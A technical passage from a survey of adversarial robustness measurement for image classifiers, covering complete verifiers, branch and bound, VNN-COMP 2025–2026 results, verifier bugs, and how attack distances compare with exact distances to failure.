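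The evaluator also has to estimate $p$ from samples, so the certificate holds only with high probability, and Salman and colleagues leave smoothing outside their framework. At 99.9% confidence per image, up to one certificate in a thousand may be wrong on average. The ceiling on the worst-case failure probability uses all the certificates at once, and each wrong one can make it too low by at most $1/N$. Adding $k/N$ to the ceiling therefore keeps it valid even if $k$ certificates are wrong.

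### Estimates from samples

The CLEVER score relies on sampled gradients, so even a correct score is not a proof. In the two-ReLU example, the gradient's ℓ1 size is 2 on the three quarters of the ball where at least one ReLU is on. Even a small sample will almost certainly include a point from this region and give the correct distance of 1/2.

PT-LiRPA, a method from 2025, adds sampling to linear bound propagation. It runs sampled inputs through the network and uses the hidden units' values to estimate tighter ranges for them than a proof would allow. The triangles shrink and the reported radii grow, but the result holds only with a stated probability.

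In the example, estimated ranges that are too narrow can make the reported radius exceed the true distance to failure, which is 0.5. The inputs of both ReLUs run from −2ε to 2ε. Suppose the verifier used the range of sampled values without any correction. If the samples covered only 80% of the true range, the sum of the top edges would be at most 2.6ε and the reported radius would be 0.385, which happens to be below the true distance. If they covered only 40%, the reported radius would be 0.556, and the ball of that radius contains failures.

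## Exact distances from complete verification

A relaxation lets an unstable ReLU behave as if it were partly on and partly off. A complete verifier handles the on and off cases separately, so with enough time it answers every query with a proof or a counterexample. For the two-ReLU network, it returns the true distance of 1/2.

### A ReLU with a switch

Tjeng and colleagues add one binary variable per unstable ReLU. Let the unit have input $z$, output $y$ and a range $a < 0 < b$ that contains $z$, and let $s$ record whether the unit is on:

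$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y \le b\,s, \qquad y \le z - a(1-s), \qquad s \in \{0, 1\}$$

With $s = 0$, the third constraint forces $y = 0$, and the second then requires $z \le 0$. With $s = 1$, the fourth constraint gives $y \le z$, so $y = z$. The encoding is exact only because $s$ must be 0 or 1. If $s$ could take any value in between, the same constraints would describe the triangle relaxation.

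The rest of a ReLU network is linear, so standard software can solve for $d(x)$. For each wrong label $j$, the solver minimises $\|x' - x\|$ over valid images $x'$ with $f_j(x') \ge f_y(x')$. The smallest of these minima is $d(x)$. The objective is linear for ℓ1 and ℓ∞ and quadratic for ℓ2, and none of these norms needs further binary variables.

The ranges $[a, b]$ must hold for every image the solver considers. An attack shows that the nearest failure is no farther away than $u(x)$, so the ranges only need to hold within that radius. Narrower ranges save time. On a network for handwritten digits, with a fixed ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, Tjeng and colleagues needed 3.5 seconds per image on average. With ranges valid for all possible images, not just those in the ball, the average rose to 58 seconds, excluding an hour to compute those ranges once. With symmetric ranges from $-M$ to $M$, where $M$ is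 the larger of $|a|$ and $b$, it rose to 77 minutes. To compute ranges faster, they start with interval arithmetic and solve linear programs only for units that might still be unstable.

### Branch and bound

Solvers handle the binary variables by branch and bound. They first relax every switch and check whether the relaxation rules out a failure. If it doesn't, the solver picks an unstable ReLU and splits the problem into two cases, one with the unit on ($z \ge 0$, $y = z$) and one with it off ($z \le 0$, $y = 0$). Each case has one fewer triangle, and the new condition on $z$ may also narrow the ranges of other units. The solver discards any case in which the relaxation rules out a failure and splits the others again. Once a case has no triangles left, its relaxation is exact, so $k$ unstable units lead to at most $2^k$ final cases.

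Most proofs need far fewer. Take a single input that starts at 0 and can move by up to 1 in either direction, with the margin

$$m(x) = 1 - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.3)$$

The minimum margin is 0.4, at $x = 0.3$. At that point the triangle relaxation allows the first ReLU to output 0.65 instead of 0.3, so the relaxation's lower bound on the margin is −0.3 and the proof fails. Splitting on the first ReLU completes the proof, because the margin is at least 1 with the unit off and at least 0.4 with it on. The second ReLU is also unstable but doesn't need a split.

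When the solver minimises distance instead of checking a fixed radius, each open case has its own lower bound. The nearest failure found so far gives an upper bound on $d(x)$. The smallest bound among the open cases is a lower bound on $d(x)$ until it exceeds the upper bound, at which point the search is over. A run interrupted before then still returns both bounds.

α,β-CROWN, the strongest verifier in recent competitions, replaces the linear programs with linear bound propagation on a graphics processor. Satisfiability-based solvers such as Reluplex, Marabou and NeuralSAT treat each unit's on-off state as a logical variable. When a partial choice of states leads to a contradiction, NeuralSAT records a rule that excludes that combination and skips every later case that contains it. On digit networks, Tjeng and colleagues' mixed-integer solver found minimum ℓ∞ distances 100 to 1,000 times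 faster than Reluplex.

GeoCert starts in the linear region that contains $x$ and explores neighbouring regions in order of their distance from $x$, so the first decision boundary it reaches is the nearest one. If it stops before reaching a boundary, the distance it has covered is a certified lower bound. LayerCert uses the network's layered structure to explore the regions by solving fewer and smaller optimisation problems. Both methods suit inputs with a nearby failure, because the number of regions to explore grows quickly with the radius.

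### Binary search with a yes-or-no verifier

Most verifiers today answer one question at a time: is there a failure within ε of $x$? Tjeng and colleagues note that a binary search over ε turns such a verifier into a method for finding the minimum distance. Each query picks an ε inside the current bracket:

- A proof raises $l(x)$ to ε.
- A counterexample lowers $u(x)$ to the counterexample's own size, which may be smaller than ε.
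- A timeout changes neither bound.

Suppose the bracket runs from 0 to 0.1. A query at radius 0.05 proves that there is no failure within that radius, a query at 0.075 finds a failure at distance 0.071, and a query at 0.06 times out. The bracket is then 0.05 to 0.071, and the distance to failure could lie on either side of 0.06. The search can continue both below 0.06, where safety is easier to prove, and above it, where there is more room for a counterexample.

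Proofs become harder as ε approaches $d(x)$, because the smallest margin in the ball approaches zero and even a small relaxation error can then prevent a proof. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, measured this effect on small networks with polynomial units. They placed each input 0.02 from a known point on the decision boundary and ran α,β-CROWN with a limit of 300 seconds. The verifier certified five of five inputs at a radius of 0.015, four of five at 0.019 and one of five at 0.0199.

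Running queries in parallel shortens the wait. A sequential search halves the bracket with each query, so narrowing it from 0.1 to 0.001 takes seven rounds. Nine simultaneous queries at evenly spaced radii cut the bracket to a tenth, so the same narrowing takes two rounds but up to 18 queries. Some of these can stop early, because a proof at 0.05 makes every query at a smaller radius unnecessary, and a failure of size 0.071 does the same for every query at a larger one. A sequential search must also wait out each timeout before trying another radius, whereas in a parallel search the other queries may already have narrowed the bracket.

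### What NP-completeness predicts

Marro and Lombardi proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has a failure within a given ℓ∞ radius. The problem is in NP because a failing image is easy to check. To show that it is also as hard as any problem in NP, one can turn a logical formula into a network. Each logical variable becomes an input $x_i$ between 0 and 1. A clause such as "$x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_3$" becomes the term $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1 - x_3)$, which for inputs of 0 and 1 is zero exactly when the clause holds. Each input also adds a term $x_i - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_i - 1)$, which is zero only at 0 and 1. The margin is the sum of all these terms.

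The margin is never negative, and it is zero exactly where the inputs satisfy the formula. The network therefore has a failure within ℓ∞ radius 1/2 of the uniform grey input, where every coordinate is 1/2, if and only if the formula has a solution. An algorithm that answered this question for every network in polynomial time would also solve satisfiability in polynomial time, which is impossible unless P = NP.

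The theorem concerns the worst case over all networks, so it can't predict the time for a particular network and image. Even networks built from formulas may be manageable. The annual competition for neural network verifiers includes 100 such networks, with up to 100 logical variables each. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that four tools solved all 100 that year, with a limit of about 100 seconds per query.

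A failing image is a short proof of an upper bound on the distance to failure. NP-completeness implies that lower bounds have no such short proof in general, unless NP equals coNP. A branch-and-bound proof of a lower bound may consist of millions of cases.

### Unstable units matter more than size

Tjeng and colleagues compared solving times at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 on five networks that classify handwritten digits. The table shows averages per image. A wrong label is ruled out if the ranges alone prove that it can't get the highest score anywhere in the ball.

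| Network and training | ReLUs | Unstable | Labels ruled out | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, against the linear relaxation | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 3.5 |
| Small convolutional, adversarial | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 136 |
| Large convolutional, against the linear relaxation | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 | 46 |
| Fully connected, two hidden layers, adversarial | 400 | 55 | 4.8 | 3.7 |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer, against a semidefinite relaxation | 500 | 298 | 0 | 312 |

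The first two networks have identical architectures, but the second took 39 times as long. It has 4.5 times as many unstable units, and fewer wrong labels can be ruled out in advance. The slowest network has only 500 ReLUs, about 1% of the number in the large convolutional network. The solver had a limit of 1,200 seconds per image, so the averages understate the time needed for a full answer on networks with timeouts.

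These comparisons don't separate the effect of unstable units from that of the labels, since the two mostly vary together. Troxell and colleagues tested five verifiers and found that the number of input values the margin depends on also matters. When the margin depended on few input values, a larger share of unstable units hardly raised the timeout rate. They also built networks whose first layers map the whole ball to a single point, so the outputs of all later layers are constant over the ball. Four verifiers certified all five of these networks in four to six seconds on average.

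Training can therefore make a network easier to verify, but sometimes also less accurate. On the largest network that Tjeng and colleagues tested, with 107,496 units, their solver ran out of time on only 0.31% of CIFAR-10 images at a perturbation size of 8/255. But the network misclassified 73% of the images even without perturbation, and those images need no robustness proof.

### What complete verifiers can solve in 2026

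Each tool in the competition must find a proof or a counterexample within a time limit. The organisers run all tools on cloud machines of equal cost, and the time limits in one benchmark normally add up to at most six hours. The 2026 main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 queries. α,β-CROWN came first with 3,164 correct answers (94%), of which 1,982 were proofs. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Researchers at Stony Brook University had the AI tool Claude Code write Vibecheck over two months.

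α,β-CROWN also won in 2025, with 2,575 correct answers on 16 benchmarks, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The totals for the two years aren't comparable, because the main track grew. In both years, the best tools combined bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound.

The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on some of the 2026 benchmarks. Where the organisers give no time limit per query, the limit is the benchmark's total time limit divided by the number of queries.

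| Benchmark | Parameters | Time limit | Queries | Proofs | Counterexamples | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 116 s | 186 | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 200 | 123 | 0 | 61.5% |
| Traffic signs, binarised networks | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 s | 45 | 0 | 36 | 80% |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 200 | 127 | 33 | 80% |
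| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 100 s | 200 | 139 | 38 | 88.5% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 1,200 s | 18 | 18 | 0 | 100% |

When researchers first posed the ACAS Xu queries in 2017, some took days and others never finished. Three tools now solve every query within two minutes. The 18 queries for VGG-16 range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values, so the VGG-16 result is less impressive than the network's size suggests. It doesn't show that verifiers can certify ordinary ImageNet classifiers at the usual perturbation radii. The transformers have about two thousand times fewer parameters than VGG-16, but α,β-CROWN left more than a third of their queries unresolved at a radius of only 1/255.

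For the transformers and both residual-network benchmarks, the proposers removed images that simple bound propagation could certify, so verifiers would solve a larger share of an ordinary test set than of these benchmarks. SuperSimple, a minimal entry that runs a PGD attack and then α-CROWN without branching, shows how much branching adds. It solved 1,551 queries and produced 544 proofs, about a quarter as many as α,β-CROWN.

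For one new benchmark, its proposer ran α,β-CROWN on complete test sets of 10,000 images for each of six convolutional networks, all with certified training, allowing up to 1,000 seconds per query. The verifier left 2,994 of the 60,000 queries (5%) unresolved. The unresolved share ranged from 1.3% for the networks trained for 8/255 on CIFAR-10 to 14.3% for a wide network trained for 2/255. The competition used 60 of these queries, most of them slow or unsolved, with a limit of about six minutes. α,β-CROWN solved 38 and Vibecheck solved 33.

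These answers each cover one radius for one image, and finding an image's distance requires queries at several radii. If each query runs for up to 1,000 seconds, a search with seven sequential queries could take almost two hours per image.

### Rounding errors

A certificate is a theorem about exact arithmetic, but networks and most verifiers round their numbers, which can change the answer near the decision boundary. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that caused an error on one machine but not on another, so they scored the competition twice, once strictly and once with a tolerance of one millionth on the network's output.

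The tolerance let them accept more counterexamples, and each accepted counterexample refutes any proof of the same query. Among the tools that attempt real proofs, the number of wrong answers rose from 7 to 58, and all 51 additional ones were proofs that had counted as correct under strict scoring. (SobolBox, which bases its "robust" answers on samples, went from 55 to 437.)

Many of those proofs may be right. Ladner and colleagues explain that adding a tolerance changes the requirement, so a network can satisfy the original requirement but violate the relaxed one. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample counts against other tools' proofs only if it holds with no tolerance on a fixed software version. A counterexample that misses by at most 0.0001 in the output still earns points but doesn't count against those proofs. The check itself still uses rounded arithmetic. The developers of PyRAT,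 one entrant, state that its bounds account for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

### Bugs and hidden counterexamples

Software bugs can cause much larger errors than rounding does. A false counterexample would make $u(x)$ too small, but rerunning the network on it exposes the mistake. A false proof makes $l(x)$ too large, possibly by any amount, and is usually discovered only if someone finds a failure inside the certified radius.

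In 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers scored as wrong. Wrong answers include invalid or missing counterexamples as well as false proofs. Agate had 955 because of a last-minute bug in how it wrote counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94 and α,β-CROWN had one, while PyRAT, Vibecheck and three others had none.

These counts can miss false proofs, because nobody knows the right answer to most queries. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported all 200 queries as robust, while the next best tool proved 123. The benchmark's proposers had removed every image for which PGD found a failure in 1,000 restarts, so a faulty tool that always answered "robust" could also have scored 100%. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, and its transformer result needs independent confirmation.

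SoundnessBench addresses this problem with networks trained to have counterexamples that standard attacks miss. SuperSimple's PGD attack found no counterexamples on the benchmark's 60 queries. α,β-CROWN, whose team proposed the benchmark, found 45, proved 14 queries robust and gave one wrong answer, its only one in the competition. NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers. On the networks built from logical formulas, which also have known answers, SuperSimple gave 14 wrong answers and CORA gave one.

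VeriStress-GT, a collection by Troxell and colleagues, tests the opposite case with queries that are robust by construction. In one type of network, the ReLUs come in pairs. Either unit in a pair can be off somewhere in the ball, but they are never both off at the same input, which keeps the true class ahead. A relaxation that treats the units separately allows both to be off. For another type, the researchers compute the exact distance with the mixed-integer encoding and set ε slightly below it. The labels for the polynomial networks are less certain because the practical check is a numerical search from 50 starting points, which could miss a failure.

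The researchers ran five verifiers on 225 queries with a 600-second limit. α,β-CROWN correctly certified 193 and NeuralSAT 188. The other three certified between 105 and 160, partly because they didn't support some of the architectures. Several verifiers also reported failures that don't exist, for example at 99.9% of the exact distance. The researchers attribute many of these errors to numerical tolerances. Such an error moves $u(x)$ by about 0.1%, which hardly matters for a bracket.

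A bug they found in one open-source verifier was more dangerous. When they set ε above the exact distance, so that a failure certainly existed, the verifier sometimes reported that the network was robust. A classifier fails if any wrong label can win, so a proof of robustness must rule out every wrong label. One of the verifier's routines checked the wrong labels in turn but returned only the result for the last one. If an earlier label could win but the last could not, the verifier falsely certified the network. The developers have since fixed the bug.

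Comparing the two bounds catches some errors of this kind, since $l(x) > u(x)$ is impossible if both are valid. It can't catch a false proof when the attack misses the same failure. A second verifier with independent code gives some protection, although many tools share the same bound-propagation methods. The competition's organisers want to eventually require every tool to output proofs of its "robust" answers, which a separate program could then check.

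## The error on each side where the exact distance is known

On a small enough network, a complete verifier can compute $d(x)$. The gap between the two bounds then splits into an attack error, which is how far $u(x)$ lies above $d(x)$, and a verifier error, which is how far $l(x)$ lies below it. On ordinary small networks, good attacks overestimate the distance by a few per cent on average, while relaxed verifiers underestimate it by a factor of two to three under ℓ∞. The two errors are closer in size on networks with certified training.

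### Ninety cases per network

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017), Carlini, Katz and colleagues trained a handwritten-digit classifier with 20,000 weights, 24 units in each hidden layer and 97% accuracy, then made a second version by adversarial training. They ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on ten test images, targeting each of the nine wrong labels for each image. They then ran a binary search with the complete verifier Reluplex, starting from the distance the attack found and stopping when the interval containing the smallest distance was narrower than 0.001. The table covers the cases that Reluplex finished.

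| Training, norm | Finished | Attack distance | Exact distance | Average improvement per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ℓ∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary, ℓ1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarial, ℓ1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

Six cases are too few to support the 34.9%. The 11.6% in the first row mostly describes nearby failures, because the published averages imply that the 52 unfinished cases had a mean attack distance of about 0.078, nearly twice that of the finished ones.

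Some errors were much larger than the averages. In many cases the nearest failure was 30% or 40% closer than the one the attack found, which makes the attack's distance 1.4 to 1.7 times the true one. The cause was local minima. Gradient descent found the nearest failure when Carlini and colleagues first moved the image a small step towards it, but small random steps didn't help much. The errors were also correlated across labels. For one image of a 9, the exact distances were 21% to 47% shorter than the attack's. Taking the minimum over the nine labels to get the untargeted bound $u(x)$ therefore protects less against these errors than it would if they were independent.

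Attack distances were still good enough to compare the two networks. On the 35 ℓ∞ cases that Reluplex finished for both, adversarial training multiplied the average exact distance by 4.2, and the estimate from attack distances alone would have been 4.3. In seven of these cases the exact distance fell, by 12.8% on average.

### Seven attacks on 18 networks

Marro and Lombardi made the same kind of comparison under ℓ∞, with far more images and a pool of attacks. They designed three architectures for digits and three for CIFAR-10, with 1,922 to 79,510 parameters. They trained each one in three ways: with standard training, on PGD examples, and on PGD examples with pruning and a penalty on unstable ReLUs to make verification easier. After discarding images that crashed the solver, they had 2,241 digits and 2,269 CIFAR-10 images.

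For each image they kept the smallest distance any of seven attacks found. They then ran MIPVerify, the mixed-integer solver by Tjeng and colleagues, for up to two hours per image. The project used about 45,000 core-hours. On average over the networks, the mean attack distance exceeded the exact one by 4.09% for digits and 2.21% for CIFAR-10. The table gives this excess for each network and, in brackets, the share of images the solver finished.

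| Architecture | Parameters | Ordinary training | PGD examples | PGD examples, pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits A | 79,510 | 1.5% (95%) | 2.5% (99.6%) | 2.1% (82%) |
| Digits B | 2,674 | 3.4% (75%) | 4.3% (86%) | 4.8% (76%) |
| Digits C | 3,098 | 4.5% (86%) | 8.8% (97%) | 4.8% (96%) |
| CIFAR-10 A | 18,234 | 1.6% (81%) | 4.4% (83%) | 0.3% (93%) |
| CIFAR-10 B | 11,330 | 1.4% (56%) | 3.2% (59%) | 1.4% (82%) |
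| CIFAR-10 C | 1,922 | 2.1% (100%) | 3.1% (100%) | 2.4% (100%) |

Training on PGD examples raised the average excess from 3.1% to 5.2% for digits and from 1.7% to 3.6% for CIFAR-10. This increase matters more than the low overall averages because robust networks are the ones people most want to measure.

Marro and Lombardi also report that the attack distance was within 1/255 (about 0.004) of the exact distance for 80% of digits and 98% of CIFAR-10 images. This is a weak test for the inputs closest to failure, because an input with an exact distance of 0.002 would pass with an attack distance of 0.005, which is 2.5 times too large.

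The low excess depends on combining attacks. The next table shows how far the mean distance found by each attack alone exceeded the exact mean, using the slower of two groups of settings.

| Attack | Digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic Iterative Method, a close relative of PGD | 10.9% | 20.0% |
| PGD | 11.0% | 19.4% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 17.5% | 10.7% |
| Boundary walk (Brendel and colleagues) | 18.5% | 509% |
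| DeepFool | 21.6% | 6.1% |
| A single gradient step | 44.4% | 31.8% |
| Uniform random noise | 414% | 1,207% |
| Best of all seven for each image | 4.1% | 2.2% |

DeepFool was the best single attack on CIFAR-10 but one of the worst on digits, so an evaluator using only one attack could easily have picked the wrong one. The boundary walk did terribly on CIFAR-10, probably because its step size of 0.00001 was too small to get it near the image in 5,000 iterations. With 200 iterations and steps a hundred times larger, its excess fell to 51%. But when Marro and Lombardi removed one attack at a time from the pool for digits, removing the walk raised the pool's excess the most, from 4.1% to 6.8%.

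More computation did not reliably help. A faster group of settings, which took about eight hours on one desktop computer, gave 4.65% for digits and 2.04% for CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 figure is slightly better than the one from the slow settings.

The relationship between attack distance and exact distance was also nearly linear, with an average R² of 0.992 for digits and 0.997 for CIFAR-10. Marro and Lombardi used this relationship to turn attack distances into estimates that should exceed the true distance only 1% of the time. On held-out images, with the slower settings, each network's average rate was between 0.9% and 1.2%. One network did worse with the faster settings, at 4.1%. Such an estimate might be useful when no verifier finishes, but it isn't a certified bound. Fitting it requires exact distances for the same network, and nothing guarantees that the relationship holds for another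 network.

*UG100 Dataset* (Marro and Lombardi, 2022) provides the failing images and distances from all seven attacks, and the solver's bounds and running times. Anyone with a new attack can therefore compare it with exact distances, not just with other attacks.

### Certified bounds against exact distances

*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* compares certified, exact and attack distances on two tiny digit-classification networks with 20 units per layer. The exact ℓ∞ distances come from Reluplex and the attack distances from Carlini and Wagner's method. Each row of the table averages 100 correctly classified images. A failure means the network outputs one particular wrong label: the runner-up, a random one or the least likely one. The certified distances come from the tightest verifier in the comparison, which uses linear programs to bound every layer. The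 last three columns are calculated from these averages, and the gap is $u - l$.

| Network, wrong label | Certified | Exact | Attack | Exact / certified | Attack excess | Verifier's share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, runner-up | 0.020 | 0.041 | 0.044 | 2.1 | 6% | 90% |
| Two layers, random | 0.032 | 0.078 | 0.081 | 2.4 | 4% | 94% |
| Two layers, least likely | 0.046 | 0.117 | 0.122 | 2.5 | 5% | 93% |
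| Three layers, runner-up | 0.017 | 0.042 | 0.048 | 2.5 | 13% | 82% |
| Three layers, random | 0.025 | 0.068 | 0.081 | 2.8 | 19% | 77% |
| Three layers, least likely | 0.033 | 0.104 | 0.112 | 3.2 | 7% | 90% |

The verifier's error accounts for at least three quarters of the gap in every row. This error grows with the distance to the wrong label, as expected, since a larger ball loosens the relaxation.

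Fast-Lin gave slightly smaller bounds, with the exact distance up to 3.4 times the bound. It took 3 to 7 milliseconds per image, whereas Reluplex averaged between 38 seconds and 12.6 hours. The uncertified CLEVER score came closer, at 53% to 57% of the exact distance on average.

The factor of two to three is specific to ℓ∞. Reluplex gave no exact ℓ2 distances, but the attack distance is an upper bound on $d(x)$, so it limits the verifier's error. Under ℓ2, the average attack distance was 1.1 to 1.8 times the average certified bound. The optimisation behind that bound keeps the ℓ2 ball as a constraint. Fast-Lin handles the ball more crudely, and its ℓ2 bounds were about a third lower.

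Tjeng and colleagues also found that the best certified ℓ∞ bound was less than half the exact distance. They tested the same two networks, so their result confirms the exact distances with a second solver but adds no evidence about other networks. They also computed exact ℓ1 and ℓ2 distances, and found that the verifiers' bounds fell further short for the deeper network.

Complexity theory does not explain why the verifier does worse. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the smallest ℓ1 perturbation within a factor of about $\ln n$ on every ReLU network with $n$ neurons. This limits attacks as much as verifiers, because if a fast attack always came within a factor α of the minimum, dividing its answer by α would give a certified lower bound that is also within a factor α of the minimum.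 Attacks do better on these networks because the networks are far from the worst case and because an attack, unlike a verifier, doesn't have to prove anything.

With errors of this size, the lower bound on the worst-case failure probability is much closer to the true value than the upper bound is. In the earlier ten-input example, the true value is 0.42 at a budget of 0.01. Attack distances that are 4% too large give a lower bound of 0.41, while certified distances that are too small by a factor of 2.5 give an upper bound of 0.66.

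### Missed failures at a fixed radius

A small error in distance can become a large error in robust accuracy. Tjeng and colleagues measured the adversarial error, the share of test inputs with a failure within ε, for robustly trained networks. The table compares the share that PGD found with their solver's result and the best earlier certificates. The table gives a range where the solver ran out of time on some inputs. The last column shows the part of the gap between PGD and the earlier certificates that comes from failures PGD missed.

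| Network and training | ε | Clean error | PGD | Exact solver | Earlier certificates | PGD's share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Digits* | | | | | | |
| Small convolutional, certified | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 5.82% | 16% |
| | 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 17.50% | 14% |
| | 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 35.03% | 25% |
| | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 62.49% | 42% |
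| Large convolutional, certified | 0.1 | 1.19% | 2.62% | 2.73–2.74% | 4.45% | 6–7% |
| | 0.3 | 11.16% | 19.70% | 24.12–24.19% | 41.98% | 20% |
| Fully connected, adversarial | 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 15.41% | 11% |
| Fully connected, semidefinite | 0.1 | 4.18% | 11.51% | 14.36–30.81% | 34.77% | 12–83% |
| *CIFAR-10* | | | | | | |
| Small convolutional, certified | 2/255 | 39.14% | 48.23% | 49.84–50.20% | 53.59% | 30–37% |
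| Residual, certified | 8/255 | 72.93% | 76.52% | 77.29–77.60% | 78.52% | 39–54% |

(Each ε for an architecture is a separately trained network.)

PGD's miss rate is higher when misclassified inputs are excluded. On the small convolutional network, PGD missed the failure for 11% of correctly classified digits that had one within ε = 0.1, 18% at 0.2, 21% at 0.3 and 43% at 0.4.

Most of these misses were inputs whose nearest failure lay just within ε. PGD starts at a random point in the ball and succeeds only if gradient steps lead from there to a failure. Many starting points usually do when $d(x)$ is far below ε, but few do when it is only slightly below, because the ball then barely touches the failure region. When Tjeng and colleagues grouped inputs by exact distance, PGD's success rate with a single start was high at small distances and dropped sharply as the distance approached ε. At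 the same distance, PGD also did worse on networks trained for larger ε.

This explains how PGD can miss 43% of the vulnerable inputs at one radius while distance errors of a few per cent are typical elsewhere. Suppose a tenth of a test set has distances between 0.29 and 0.30. An attack whose distances are 4% too large would miss all of those inputs at ε = 0.3, so measured robust accuracy would be ten percentage points too high. A search at a slightly larger radius would find them all. Tjeng and colleagues warn that a developer could exploit this by training a network so that as many inputs as possible have failures just inside ε, which would make it look robust to PGD.

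For the network with semidefinite training, the solver's range is too wide to show whether the gap came mostly from PGD or from the certificates, but a sparser version of the network offers some evidence. Tjeng and colleagues set the smallest 80% of the first layer's weights and the smallest 25% of the second layer's to zero, which barely changed the clean error, from 4.18% to 4.22%. The solver then timed out on 3% of inputs instead of 16%, and its range for the adversarial error shrank to 15.03–18.26%. This range doesn't bound the original network's error, but if the two networks behave similarly, the original's true error is probably near the low end of its own range, and most of the gap came from the earlier certificates.

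### How far the verdict against the verifier holds

The exact measurements exclude inputs that the solver couldn't finish, and the attack errors on those inputs could be large. Marro and Lombardi dropped an average of 11.95% of the digits and 16.30% of the CIFAR-10 images. If the attack distances for the dropped digits were 50% too large, and those images were on average as far from failure as the others, the mean excess would rise from 4.1% to 9.6%. For the mean excess to reach 100%, an error of a factor of two, the attack distances for the dropped digits would have to be about nine times the true distances.

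On the ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 B network, where the solver finished only 56% of images, an overestimate by a factor of 3.3 would be enough. The best evidence against such a large hidden error comes from CIFAR-10 C, where the solver finished every image for all three versions of the network and the excess was only 2.1% to 3.1%. The UG100 dataset also includes the solver's bounds, which limit how wrong the attacks can be on unfinished images.

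The choice of networks is a bigger concern. Marro and Lombardi spent about four months looking for reasonably accurate architectures that MIPVerify could solve, then about three months tuning the attacks by hand on other images from the same test sets. Five of the six architectures have a single hidden layer, and attacks may do worse on deeper networks. In the comparison with Reluplex, adding one layer raised the excess of Carlini and Wagner's attack from 4–6% to 7–19%, although two networks are too few to establish a trend.

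The CIFAR-10 networks also have low accuracy, classifying 32% to 56% of images correctly, 45% on average. Marro and Lombardi measure the distance to the nearest change in the predicted label and don't mention filtering out misclassified images, so more than half of their CIFAR-10 distances probably belong to images that are already failures, with $d(x) = 0$ by the definition used here. The averages don't show whether the attacks did equally well on correctly classified images.

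None of these networks came from a defence designed to defeat attacks. Gradient masking can make the attack error far larger than any error in these experiments, so the small average excess on these networks is not evidence of a small error on networks with masked gradients.

With certified training, the attack accounts for a larger share of the gap, even without masking. This training is designed to make the certificates tight, so the verifier causes less of the gap. In the results from Tjeng and colleagues, PGD's misses account for up to about half of it. Salman and colleagues' certified digit network showed the same shift at ε = 0.3.

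The verifier's share of the gap also depends on how recent the method is and how long it is allowed to run. The factor of two to three is for 2018 relaxations that treat each neuron separately and don't branch. Chiu and colleagues' 2026 method, which uses branch and bound, closed the gap completely at one radius on a digit network.

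## The gap on networks too large to solve exactly

When no solver finishes, we can't tell how far each bound is from the true distance to failure, but we can still measure the gap between the bounds. Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) did this in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* for 31 networks covering handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. The gaps ranged from the smallest their method could detect to several times the certified radius.

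### One hour per query

For each network, Bosman and colleagues took 100 test images and kept those it classified correctly. They ran a binary search over a fixed grid of ℓ∞ radii up to 0.4, with a limit of one hour per query. The grid points were 0.002 apart for digits and 1/255 (about 0.004) apart for the other two datasets. They ran most queries with α,β-CROWN on GPUs with 11 GB of memory. For the fully connected digit networks, they used an older branch-and-bound verifier on CPUs.

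$l(x)$ is the largest grid radius within which the verifier proved there is no failure, and $u(x)$ is the smallest grid radius at which it found one. The table shows results for 16 of the networks. An input counts as open if at least one query between $l$ and $u$ didn't finish, and as blank if no query finished at any radius. Both averages exclude blank inputs.

| Network | Training | Average gap, $u - l$ | Average $l$ | Open | Blank |
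|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, small fully connected | ordinary | 0.002 | 0.031 | 5% | 0% |
| | adversarial (PGD) | 0.003 | 0.268 | 35% | 0% |
| Digits, small convolutional | ordinary | 0.012 | 0.138 | 76% | 0% |
| | adversarial (PGD) | 0.037 | 0.159 | 98% | 0% |
| | certified | 0.006 | 0.149 | 73% | 0% |
| Digits, medium convolutional | ordinary | 0.016 | 0.127 | 78% | 0% |
| | adversarial (PGD, 0.1) | 0.053 | 0.133 | 99% | 0% |
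| | adversarial (PGD, 0.3) | 0.036 | 0.288 | 100% | 0% |
| Traffic signs, seven-layer fully connected | ordinary | 0.010 | 0.007 | 63% | 0% |
| | adversarial (PGD) | 0.029 | 0.015 | 85% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | ordinary | 0.007 | 0.000 | 39% | 22% |
| | adversarial (one step) | 0.024 | 0.010 | 44% | 54% |
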